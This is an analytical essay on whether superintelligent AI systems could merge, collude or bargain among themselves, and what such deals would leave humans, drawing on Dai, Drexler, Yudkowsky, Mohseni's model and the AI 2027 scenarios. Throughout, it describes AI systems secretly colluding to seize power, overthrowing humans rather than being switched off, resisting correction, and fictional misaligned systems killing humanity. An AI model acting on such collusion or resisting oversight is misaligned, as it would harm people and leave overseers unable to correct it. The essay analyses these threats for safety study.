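Two AI systems that stay separate each have to keep making sure that the other sticks to the deal. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that they could avoid this by merging. He compared them to companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because employees don't always act in the owners' interests.

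Two AI systems might avoid both sets of costs by building a joint successor, whose goal would be a weighted average of theirs, and giving it everything they own. They would need to check the successor only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what code an existing system is running. He concluded that any society of AI systems might choose to merge into a single one.

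In symbols, let *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how well an outcome serves each system's goals. The successor would choose the outcome that maximises

*w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *w* is A's weight, a number between 0 and 1. This formula allows for almost any efficient deal. If the systems can use lotteries, every outcome on the Pareto frontier maximises this sum for some *w*. Choosing *w* is therefore how they settle the terms.

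Choosing the weights can be awkward. Suppose A wants paperclips and B wants staples, and a tonne of steel makes either 1 million paperclips or 800,000 staples. With equal weights, the successor gets more value per tonne from paperclips, so it makes only paperclips and B gets nothing. If B's weight rises to 0.6, the successor makes only staples and A gets nothing.

The result is smoother if each extra paperclip matters less to A the more it already has, and the same is true of staples for B. For instance, if both utility functions are logarithmic, a weight of 0.6 for A gives it 60% of the steel. Systems without diminishing returns could divide the steel before merging, or hold a lottery.

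Dai's argument seems to require systems with explicit goals that someone could write down and average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts that AI systems would have such goals. Without them, merging the goals of AI systems would be no more realistic than merging those of humans.

Dai replied in the same discussion that he expected systems that keep improving themselves to end up with explicit goals, because such goals are easier to protect from drift and manipulation. Even without explicit goals, he argued, two systems could negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. He thought humans could do nothing comparable, except perhaps having and raising children together. He also expected systems with simple goals, such as making paperclips, to find merging easier, which he considered bad news for humans.

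These answers are forecasts, and nobody has seen two AI systems merge in this way. Dai has also pointed out that a system that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. He worried that such systems would then lose out to rivals that were free to merge, although their difficulty merging might also seem a reason to build them.

### Understanding each other without special devices

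Two systems might also cooperate without reading each other's code, if they reason so similarly that each can work out the other's decision from its own. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma for this kind of reason. Because both face the same problem and reason equally well, each can expect the other to choose as it does, and both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The argument assumes that knowing the other player thinks like you is enough, a claim that Barasz and colleagues describe as controversial.

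Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, expects superintelligent systems to reason more and more alike, because some ways of reasoning are better than others and all the systems will find the better ones. He considers this argument and the one about joint successors plausible, but he thinks neither is necessary, because it is enough that the AI systems can communicate with each other faster and more fully than they can with humans.

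He illustrates this with the story of a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible and would require little of the nation, which seriously considers it.

But the two nations' representatives meet much more often with each other than with the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. The other nation learns of the offer and makes a better one. The nations feel no loyalty to each other, but they divide the land between them and the tribe gets nothing, because it isn't there when they bargain.

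This argument makes fewer assumptions than the others because it doesn't rely on proofs, merged goals or even much trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer on AI risk, thinks AI systems might need even less than this. In the discussion of Dai's argument, he points out that the conquistadors took large territories while fighting each other.

But a story and some examples from colonial history can't show how often the weaker party loses. Ruthenis's story also depends on the two nations having a long shared history, whereas two AI systems with different designs might be strange to each other. Today's language models learn from human writing, so in some respects they might understand humans better than an unfamiliar AI system.

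Humans may also be better able to make promises that others can trust, because they have courts and contracts, and many of them want to keep those institutions working. An AI system that proposes a secret plot to seize power is proposing to break the rules around it, so its partner has reason to wonder whether it will keep its word afterwards. But humans might be too slow or too suspicious to make a good offer, and they might be unable to tell which of two superintelligent systems was telling the truth about the other.

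### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion between superintelligent systems that answer questions "can readily be avoided". He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most selfish superintelligent system. He thinks systems that differ in their knowledge, abilities and roles won't automatically collude.

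He also objects to the word "superintelligences" because it suggests minds with aims of their own. He prefers to speak of systems that perform tasks at a superintelligent level. Some of these might be too narrow to have a stake in a plot.

Suppose 20 systems know about a plot and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they choose independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If they think so alike that they always make the same choice, that chance is 95%. Adding more systems therefore makes a report more likely only if their choices are at least partly independent.

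Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think you can get them to defect. Each could estimate how the others were likely to think, and cooperate if they seemed likely enough to cooperate too. He added that humans who could predict the systems well enough to join in wouldn't need 20 of them, because they could make a deal with one.

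A critic answered that dismissing promising approaches would require something like a theorem. Yudkowsky said he didn't expect anyone to produce a formal proof, and he agreed that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include one that defected. He was predicting how the systems that current training methods are likely to produce would behave. He also accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked what anyone could do with them that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler thought people could use the weaker systems to build strong defences in advance.

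Two systems with unrelated goals can gain from a deal even if each wants the whole universe for itself. Another participant argued that they would then have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans. But suppose each values getting the universe at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If humans would otherwise switch them both off, both would rather overthrow the humans and flip a coin for the universe, because the coin flip is worth 0.5 to each and being switched off is worth 0.

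The gain disappears only if their goals are direct opposites, so that each values the other's victory at −1. The coin flip is then worth 0, no better than being switched off. Few pairs of goals are direct opposites, so the systems usually have something to agree on. One of them might still get a better deal from humans.

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about which systems people will build. Yudkowsky's prediction would fit a few very capable systems that have broad goals and communicate freely, while Drexler's would fit many narrow systems with little contact. One commenter found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups but agreed with Yudkowsky about two systems playing an unconstrained game. No experiment has tested either prediction on superintelligent systems.

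### What the systems would have to verify

A deal between superintelligent systems usually requires at least one of them to check whether the other will keep its promise. The writer who questioned Dai's argument compared reading an AI system's code to coordinating with people by looking at their brain scans. A neural network's code is mostly a huge table of numbers, and researchers can't yet read a system's goals from it. Running a copy of the other system would help only if the copy couldn't detect that it was being tested.

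In the scenario *AI 2027*, two rival AI systems build a joint successor. The blogger Gatlen, in a 2025 response, lists further obstacles to doing this. If one system is much more capable than the other, the weaker one may be unable to tell whether the successor has the agreed goals. A network's values may also be so mixed up with everything else it has learned that nobody can move them into another system. Building the successor also takes time, during which humans might become suspicious or a third system might overtake both.

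Gatlen estimates about a 90% chance that the stronger system would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with high accuracy. He says this number is intuition and admits he knows little about verifiable contracts, so his list of obstacles is more useful than the estimate.

Gatlen suggests that the systems might prefer a lottery to a merger. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both systems, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger one in control, and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker one in control. They could agree to draw lots instead, with an 80% chance for the stronger and 20% for the weaker, and delete the loser. Each would double its chance of winning, and they wouldn't have to combine their values. But the loser would have to let itself be deleted, and as Gatlen says, the systems might have no neutral third party to enforce this.

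In 2008, Dai thought systems that couldn't merge might instead change their own goals to a shared one, with a trusted third party checking that they had done so. But he saw a similar limit, since no third party would remain once only two systems were left.

These obstacles may be smaller for a superintelligence than they look now. Ruthenis expects superintelligent systems to work out how to specify their own goals and give them reliably to a successor. Humans haven't solved this problem, known as the alignment problem, for the systems they build. Another suggestion is for two systems to build the successor at a site they both monitor and hand over their resources gradually, so that neither risks much at any step.

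He thinks this explains why humans couldn't sign the agreement. They couldn't check that the successor gave their values any weight, and the AI systems would have no reason to show them how. His argument assumes that AI systems learn how to check this before humans do, or at least that they keep the method to themselves. Yudkowsky's claim that humans would be left out also depends on a gap between what AI systems and humans can check.

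AI systems might gradually get better at coordinating, and their first attempts could then be clumsy enough for humans to notice. But the systems might also wait to try until they were good at it.

### Agreement on what?

Even perfect verification wouldn't determine what the systems agreed on. Tennenholtz proved that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable, a result game theorists call a folk theorem. In the game between A and B, for example, they could submit programs under which B always keeps quiet and A reports half the time, which gives A 4 on average and B 1.5. If either program departs from this plan, the other reports and the player who departed gets at most 1, so the unequal deal is as stable as the equal one.

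In their paper on FairBot, Barasz and colleagues note that in more complicated games, programs like theirs would still have to bargain over which cooperative outcome to choose. They leave open how three agents that can read each other's code would divide a prize they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

None of these models includes a payoff for outsiders. Keeping quiet could represent hiding a plan to seize power or, with the same payoffs, holding back from a war in which humans would die. The proofs that the systems can cooperate would be identical in both cases.

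## What humans get from a bargain they are not party to

Two AI systems that can enforce almost any agreement still have to choose one. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting such choices. A party's gain is what an agreement gives it beyond the *disagreement point*, which is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. Under Nash's rule, the parties choose the agreement that makes the product of their gains largest.

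Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. First, no party could do better without another doing worse. Second, parties in identical positions get identical terms. Third, changing the units in which a party's payoff is measured doesn't change the agreement. Fourth, removing an option the parties would have rejected anyway doesn't change it either. None of these conditions concerns the agreement's effect on outsiders.

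### Dividing 100 units

Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Humans hold 10 but can't defend them, and two AI systems that don't care about humans hold the rest. A fight between the systems would destroy 20 units, leaving each system with 40 and humans with none.

The systems could leave the humans' 10 units alone and split the other 90. Each would get 45, which is 5 more than from fighting, and the product of their gains would be 5 × 5 = 25. If they split all 100 units equally, each would gain 10 and the product would be 100. Splitting them 55 and 45 would give 15 × 5 = 75. The equal split of all 100 units has the largest product, so the systems choose it and humans get nothing.

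The systems didn't mean to harm the humans. They took the 10 units because each could gain 5, and neither lost anything it valued when the humans lost everything. In experiments, people don't consistently bargain as Nash's rule predicts, and superintelligent systems might not either. But any bargaining rule under which the two systems waste nothing they value leaves these humans with nothing.

If humans could veto any deal and so force a fight, they would still end up worse off than before the talks. The three parties would share the 20 units that a deal saves, and under Nash's rule each would gain about 6.7 compared with a fight. Humans would then have about 6.7 units, which is more than the zero a fight would leave them but less than the 10 they started with.

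This happens because the humans' disagreement point is lower than their *pre-AI baseline*, which is how well off they were before the AI systems existed. Bargaining protects a party only against doing worse than its disagreement point. A stronger party can also lower a weaker party's disagreement point before bargaining begins, for instance by buying the power stations the weaker party relies on.

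### Mohseni's model

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses this gap between the two points to examine the common hope that humans will stay well off because AI systems will keep needing them. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would without each other.

Mohseni treats all AI systems as one party for most of his results. This fits systems that have already agreed among themselves, and it fits a joint successor exactly, but it would describe rivals poorly. Humans are the other party, so they at least get to bargain, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they won't. If humans and the AI systems reach no deal, humans get their disagreement payoff.

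The parties divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *y* and the AI gets the rest. Three numbers describe the AI:

- Capability, κ, is how much of what it wants the AI can produce from a unit of resources. For an AI that wants paperclips, it could be the number of paperclips per tonne of steel.
- Independence, θ, is the share of its productivity that the AI keeps when humans stop cooperating. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
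- Care, α, runs from 0, for an AI that gives human welfare no weight, to 1, for an AI that wants nothing else.

Humans can work only if their share *y* is at least a minimum *m*, which covers things like food, housing and institutions. The AI produces κ(1 − *y*) if *y* is at least *m*, and only θ times as much if *y* is smaller. Its total payoff is (1 − α) times what it produces plus α times the human payoff.

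Mohseni models the human payoff as 1 − *e*<sup>−*sy*</sup>, where *y* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with *y*, but each additional bit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, humans held everything and *s* was 1, so their baseline payoff, *b*, was about 0.632. AI technology raises *s*, so humans can reach *b* with a smaller share of resources, *x*. If *s* is 10, *x* is 0.1.

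### What humans can get by being useful

Start with an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. It leaves them resources only as payment for their help.

If it takes everything, humans stop cooperating and it produces κθ. If it leaves them a share *y* that keeps them working, it produces κ(1 − *y*). It therefore prefers the deal only when 1 − *y* is greater than θ, which means that it will pay humans less than 1 − θ. The payment also has to be at least *m*, or humans can't work, and more than *x*, or they are no better off than before AI. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

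θ < 1 − (the larger of *m* and *x*).

Suppose *x* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.05. An AI with an independence of 0.8 loses a fifth of its output without humans, so it would give up as much as a fifth of the resources for their help. Humans need a tenth to restore their baseline, so a deal is possible. At an independence of 0.95, the AI would give up at most a twentieth, so no deal it would accept can restore the human baseline.

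Capability doesn't appear in the condition. An AI that becomes ten times as capable gets ten times as much from human help, but it could also produce ten times as much alone. Greater capability therefore doesn't reduce its reason to trade with humans unless it also comes to depend on them less. This is another problem for the strong version of the claim, that power alone endangers humans.

Mohseni expects AI systems to depend less on humans as they become more capable, learning to do all human work while robots take over chipmaking. He says explicitly that this is an assumption. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, AI systems may continue to depend on people.

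A partner that is no longer needed can be lost, as a case from biology shows. Mitochondria, which supply energy in plant and animal cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and they have lasted inside other cells for a very long time. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage what the AI produces. Suppose they could destroy 15% of what a fully independent AI would produce, perhaps by wrecking data centres. The AI would give up nearly 15% of the resources to prevent that, which is more than the 10% that humans need. But if the AI becomes ten times as capable and humans can still do only the same amount of damage, the threat is worth just 1.5% of the resources. Mohseni doesn't count such a relationship as mutualism, because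 the AI would do better if humans weren't there. The AI would also have a motive to disarm them.

### Bargaining power

Even when a deal that benefits both sides exists, the parties may reach a different one. Mohseni gives the AI a bargaining power between 0 and 1 to represent advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. As this number approaches 1, humans get only their disagreement payoff or the payoff from the minimum share that keeps them working, whichever is larger.

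In the example, humans had a payoff of 0.632 before AI. If a breakdown in bargaining would halve that to about 0.32, they accept the minimum share of 5%, which gives them about 0.39. They can end up worse off in this way even if the AI could produce nothing without them, much as the only employer in a town may depend completely on its workers and still pay them very little.

Bargaining power can therefore hurt humans long before the AI stops needing them. In one illustration, Mohseni lets the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, along with what humans would lose in a breakdown. He sets *x* at a third, so a deal that benefits both sides exists until the AI's independence reaches 0.67. But the deal the parties reach drops below the human baseline when independence is about 0.34.

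He also tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. In 62% of them, a deal would have benefited both sides without any care on the AI's part, but the parties reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely such an outcome is.

If several identical human groups can supply what the AI needs, it buys from whichever asks least, and they undercut each other until none gets more than its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the supply. To keep their bargaining power, humans would have to control something the AI can't get elsewhere and refuse to undercut each other.

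A small group of humans may control such a bottleneck. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. This group stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI's care to be 0.81 when its independence is 0.5. The gap is partly due to Mohseni's assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more in a breakdown. Without those two assumptions, they would need no care at an independence of 0.5.

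### How much care would be enough?

If the AI is fully independent and humans can't harm or hinder it, it has nothing to gain by trading with them. It will then leave them resources only if it cares about them.

Leaving humans the share *x* restores their baseline payoff *b* and costs the AI κ*x* of its own output. In the AI's total payoff, the human payoff counts with weight α and the lost output with weight 1 − α. The AI therefore gains α*b* and loses (1 − α)κ*x*. The gain is larger than the loss only if

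α > κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*).

A share larger than *x* wouldn't get round this limit, because each further unit does less for humans and costs the AI just as much. The formula comes only from asking whether the AI does better with the deal than without humans, so it holds for any bargaining rule. With *b* = 0.632, it gives these minimum levels of care:

| Capability κ | Humans need 10% of resources | Humans need 1% of resources |
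|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

An AI whose care reaches the minimum may still leave humans less than they need. It would rather leave them the share *x* than nothing, but if it has all the bargaining power, it can choose the share it likes best, which may be smaller than *x*. When humans need 10% of the resources, such an AI leaves them enough only if its care is above 0.73 at a capability of 10, or above 0.96 at a capability of 100.

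These numbers depend on the units. Suppose an AI could make 120 paperclips from all the resources. If you count single paperclips, κ is 120 and the required care is 0.95. If you count them by the dozen, κ is 10 and the required care is 0.61, even though the AI and the deal are the same. Mohseni therefore warns against reading anything into a particular value of α.

A high care value doesn't mean the AI gives most of what it has to humans, either. In the same model, a fully independent AI with a capability of 100, a care of 0.97 and all the bargaining power would leave humans about 12% of the resources. So the result needn't conflict with Christiano's argument, in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI's willingness to spend a tiny share of its resources on humans could be enough for it to spare them.

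Mohseni makes one claim that holds in any fixed units, that the required care approaches 1 as capability grows. This depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to what that unit would do for humans at their baseline. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips wouldn't satisfy this premise, because once it had them, extra steel would be useless to it.

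The instrumental convergence thesis supports part of the premise, but it doesn't show that the value of each extra unit keeps rising with capability. When Mohseni reran his 16,384 combinations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, none required a care of 0.9 or more, compared with 42% when the value did grow. So the claim that only near-perfect alignment is enough is much less robust than the claim that an independent AI has to care to some degree.

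An AI also has to care about the right thing. Suppose it has learned to care about a measured stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction, which responds only half as strongly as welfare itself. By Mohseni's formula, a care level of 0.95 for the stand-in has the same effect as a care level of 0.90 for actual welfare. At a capability of 100, with humans needing 10% of the resources, the minimum care level for actual welfare is 0.94, so 0.95 would be enough if the AI cared about welfare itself, but it is too little for the stand-in.

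### Would humans always have something to sell?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that humans could keep well-paid work even if AI did every job better. He relies on *comparative advantage*, which means being good at something relative to the other things you could do. Everyone has a comparative advantage at something, even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything.

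In Smith's example, the same computing power can do either an hour of a doctor's work, worth $1,000, or engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in an hour. But using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to let the human see the patient. Smith thinks this will hold even as AI becomes cheaper and more abundant, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for AI.

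Smith says that this outcome is possible but not guaranteed. It requires some limit on AI that doesn't apply to humans, and he thinks computing power may be one, because chip factories are expensive and difficult to build. But humans also need energy, so if the owners of AI could turn energy into computing power easily enough, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their owners had better uses for the land and effort needed to keep them.

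He gives human examples as well. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, and nearby households sometimes run short. He mentions the view that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In a repost about two years later, he says the economic danger of AI is more that it will use up the land and energy than that it will take all the jobs, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much.

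Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve. He also assumes that humans own the AI and receive the profits. Both assumptions are reasonable for the next few years, but they depend on humans having a good deal of leverage, so they don't address the fear that superintelligent systems will divide up resources without asking a government.

In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means only that humans add something to what the AI produces, so the AI's independence is below 1. Humans would stay at their baseline only if they added more than they need. If the AI would lose 3% of its output without human work, it will pay at most 3% of the resources for that work. Humans who need 10% would have jobs and still be much worse off than before. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about wages, that comparative advantage doesn't ensure that there will be enough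 jobs or that they will pay enough to live on.

Comparative advantage also explains why people benefit from trading with someone, but it doesn't explain why they would respect what that person owns. In the example with 100 units, the humans might well have been able to do useful work for the AI systems. But the systems could take the humans' 10 units without giving anything in return, so they would have had reason to keep the humans alive as workers only if the work was worth more to them than the resources needed to do so.

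### Would humans be too cheap to neglect?

AI might make the economy so productive that humans need only a tiny fraction of it. Mohseni agrees that looking after them would then take few resources. In the table, cutting the share that humans need from 10% to 1% lowers the minimum care from 0.94 to 0.61 at a capability of 100. If resources become more productive in human hands as fast as they do in the AI's, the required care stops rising.

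But an AI doesn't have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. In Yudkowsky's example, the billionaire Bernard Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can easily afford it. Growth in the AI's resources helps humans only if the AI already cares about them somewhat or they still have some leverage.

Mohseni also doubts that human needs can keep shrinking as fast as an AI's uses for resources grow. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs, but only up to a point.

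The share of resources that humans need could keep shrinking, because AI systems could gather resources from the rest of the solar system while human needs stayed the same. This wouldn't lower the required care in Mohseni's formula. If the total became ten times as large, humans would need a tenth of the share they needed before, but the AI could also produce ten times as much from the whole, so it would give up exactly as much as before by leaving humans their land. This assumes that the AI values every extra paperclip equally. The share would matter to an AI that cared less about each extra paperclip the more it had.

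### Would AI systems simply leave humans alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that unaligned AI systems with legal rights, such as the right to own property, would have less reason to rebel. In the discussion below the post, he adds that once humans hardly matter to the economy, harming them would be easier for AI systems but also less important. He compares humans in that position to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of other people's plans. Others therefore have no reason to act against hunter-gatherers, though they might if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

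Mohseni accepts that if AI systems can get what they want without taking anything humans have, humans lose nothing when bargaining fails, so their disagreement point is as good as their baseline. The partnership between humans and AI ends once AI neither needs humans nor cares about them, but humans end up worse off than before AI only if they also lose something they had.

In the example with 100 units, suppose the two AI systems had no use for the 10 units that humans hold and could reach a deal without disturbing humans. The systems would divide the other 90 units and leave humans exactly as they were. The deal wouldn't hurt humans, even though they would have no part in it and no partnership with either system.

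So Barnett's argument works if AI systems would harm humans only to remove an obstacle, but not if they want what humans have. Hunter-gatherers lost much of their land to farmers who wanted it, whether or not the hunter-gatherers were in anyone's way. AI systems with insatiable goals will want land, energy and materials, and they could get them without a war by outbidding humans.

Barnett anticipates a version of this objection, that AI systems might treat humans as people treat wild animals when they clear a forest. He expects humans to fare better than animals for three reasons. Unlike animals, they can negotiate, trade and form agreements. They might also enhance themselves enough to keep up with AI systems. And those systems might adopt norms against harming weaker agents, since each could one day be weaker itself, just as people who protect the elderly expect to grow old themselves.

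The last reason applies best where there are many AI systems and newer ones keep overtaking older ones. Systems that had already divided up the future, or a joint successor that controlled what came after it, would have much less reason to worry about being overtaken. Being able to negotiate is useful too, but the humans who negotiated for 6.7 units were fully able to negotiate.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a harsher objection in the same discussion. If AI systems don't care about humans, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe humans out and take their property. Barnett had pointed out that rational parties can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. Byrnes replies that as war becomes less risky for the AI systems, the settlement gets worse for humans, until all they are offered is that "they're allowed to die painlessly if they don't resist". Both sides would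 still prefer this to war. His example is extreme but consistent with Nash's theory, in which a peaceful settlement can be as bad for the weaker party as having no agreement.

Barnett answered that he didn't think such extortion would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed. He thought AI systems would create more value overall and humans could still secure something like a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this. The extra value alone wouldn't guarantee that outcome, since it might all go to the AI systems. In the example with 100 units, the agreement saves 20 units that a fight would have destroyed, and humans get none of them.

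Barnett is more convincing when he says that losing power isn't the same as becoming poorer. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he asks critics to distinguish bad outcomes from one in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living. This is possible in Mohseni's model. If AI made resources 200 times as productive in human hands, humans could return to their baseline with half a percent of them. Even Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, wrote in reply to Barnett that an AI takeover could plausibly leave the surviving humans better off on average, though he also thought that many people might die in it.

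In one extension of the model, Mohseni supposes that humans value being able to correct the AI as well as living comfortably, and that no increase in consumption would make up for losing this ability completely. An AI with goals of its own then has a reason to resist correction, even if its goals are limited and supporting humans takes few resources. The more likely humans are to succeed in correcting the AI, the more it has to care about them before it will accept their oversight. If human control and human consumption count equally, and the AI expects to achieve its goal fully when left alone, the level of care required is 0.5 when humans would succeed half the time and 0.67 when they would always succeed.

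## How the terms of an agreement change the result for humans

What superintelligent systems agree on affects how much humans keep. In the example with 100 units, two AI systems divided everything between them and humans lost the 10 units they had, because neither system gave any weight to what humans had. If one of them does, the systems reach a different agreement and humans keep something. The example therefore doesn't show that every agreement between such systems would be about equally bad for humans.

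### One system that cares

Suppose system A likes humans to have resources, while system B still wants resources only for itself. If humans have *h* units, A values this as much as having 10 × ln(1 + *h*) more units of its own, where ln is the natural logarithm. So A values 1 unit held by humans as much as about 7 more of its own, and 9 units as much as about 23. As before, a fight would leave each system with 40 units and humans with nothing. Assume that no humans would survive it.

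Each extra unit in human hands matters less to A than the last. When humans have *h* units, A values a little more for them at 10/(1 + *h*) per unit, which falls to 1 when *h* is 9. A would therefore rather give units to humans than keep them only until humans have 9. B doesn't mind what A does with A's share. So as long as A keeps anything for itself, any deal that wastes nothing leaves humans exactly 9 units. Under Nash's rule, A gets 34 of the other 91 and B gets 57. Each system is then 17 better off, by its own standards, than after a fight.

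| Weight A gives to human holdings | Humans get | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 34 | 57 |
| 20 | 19 | 10.5 | 70.5 |

Humans started with 10 units. They lose a little when the weight is 10, break even at 11, and nearly double their holdings at 20. At a weight of 1 or less they get nothing, because even the first small amount of resources is worth no more to A in human hands than in its own. Humans have no vote or leverage in any of these cases, and the systems' power is the same in every row.

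B does better the more A cares about humans, although B doesn't care about them itself. B gets 57 units when A's weight on humans is 10, compared with 50 when A is as indifferent as B. A fight would kill the humans, which A wants to prevent and B doesn't mind, so A gives B a larger share in return for not fighting. The humans' 9 units and B's extra 7 both come out of A's share.

This extra profit depends on the fight being deadly to humans. If humans would survive the fight, A could support them afterwards from its own 40 units, and it would have less to fear from fighting. The deal would still leave humans 9 units, but A would get 41 and B only 50. An indifferent system dealing with one that cares about humans therefore has a reason to make any fight as dangerous to them as it can.

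### Many systems that each care a little

The example also works with several systems that each care too little about humans to help them without a deal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a similar problem among people. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Each person may care more about their own projects and contribute nothing, yet all of them might prefer a deal in which everyone contributes.

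Suppose that instead of A and B there are 20 systems, the number in Yudkowsky's point 34, and that each values human holdings at just ln(1 + *h*). A system that alone gave humans 0.95 of a unit would value the result at only 0.67, so none gives anything without an agreement. But if all 20 give 0.95, humans get 19 units, which each system values at 3. Every system gains from this agreement, and humans end up with nearly twice what they started with.

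This is a counterexample to the conditional version of the claim, in which systems that care little about humans endanger them whatever the terms of the agreement. In this case the agreement saves the humans, because no system acting alone would have spared them anything.

The result requires all 20 systems to care about the same thing. If each had its own idea of a good life for humans, they might be unable to pool their resources to provide one. Dislike adds up as care does, so if one of the 20 disliked human prosperity 20 times as strongly as each of the others liked it, the efficient deal would leave humans nothing.

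### Three scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written three detailed stories in which AI systems make a deal. Two are the alternative endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The third is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The companies and systems in all three stories are fictional.

| Scenario | Who makes the deal | Secret terms | Result for humans |
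|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 (US) and DeepCent-2 (China), both misaligned | A joint successor pursues both systems' goals | Nearly everyone dies in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4 (US), aligned, and DeepCent-2, misaligned | Safer-4 gets most of space and a free hand on Earth | Humans survive and settle the solar system |
| 2026 scenario | Elara-3 (US), aligned, and Deep-2 and Agent-4, both misaligned | Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% and Earth | Humans survive but lose three-quarters of space |

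In all three futures, the systems design a new AI called Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and governments adopt it as part of a peace treaty. The public is delighted with the treaty in the slowdown ending and relieved but uneasy in the 2026 scenario. In the race ending, humans live well for a while under Consensus-1, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. The AI waits because waiting makes it more certain to win. Once its factories need the land where people live, it kills them with biological weapons. Someone who read only the public treaty could not have told this future from the other two.

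The two endings differ mainly in whether either party to the secret deal cares about humans. In the race ending, neither does. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the American developer shuts down its misaligned system, rebuilds it so that researchers can read its reasoning, and has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, a few months later. They also assume that the US still has far more computing power than China, which gives Safer-4 the stronger bargaining position.

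The 2026 scenario is less favourable to the aligned system, for a reason similar to why B profits in the example. Elara-3 and the US would probably win an all-out conflict, and Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their own chance of a takeover at only 10%. But Deep-2 and Agent-4 have built up conventional and biological weapons, and they know that Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and would rather have a small share for certain than risk everything. So they ask for more than their strength would justify and get three-quarters of space.

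In both hopeful stories, the misaligned systems have little interest in Earth. This makes the deal easy, because Earth is a tiny part of what the systems are dividing and the aligned system values it highly. A misaligned system that needed Earth's factories and energy to get into space would demand much more for leaving Earth alone. In the race ending, Consensus-1 fills Earth with factories before it spreads through the solar system.

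The hopeful stories are also better for some humans than for others. DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state, in return for a few per cent more of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the peace treaty. People who have no system in the talks get whatever terms other people's systems choose for them.

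These stories illustrate how a deal might go, but they aren't evidence that it would go that way. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of theirs is guesswork. The 2026 scenario's main author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. A note in the scenario says the deal could plausibly have collapsed into world war. Kokotajlo finds the story a bit too fast and too optimistic. The same group used Consensus-1 three times, but this adds little confirmation. The later scenario borrowed it after two other endings ran into problems, and its author wonders whether this was a lack of imagination.

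### Poland and Belgium

Strong states have often settled the fate of weaker ones, with very different results. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of Poland's territory. Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and dividing Polish land helped the three powers avoid a war among themselves. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three powers divided what was left. Poland didn't become independent again until 1918. As in the original 100-unit example, the stronger parties kept the peace through an agreement that harmed an outsider.

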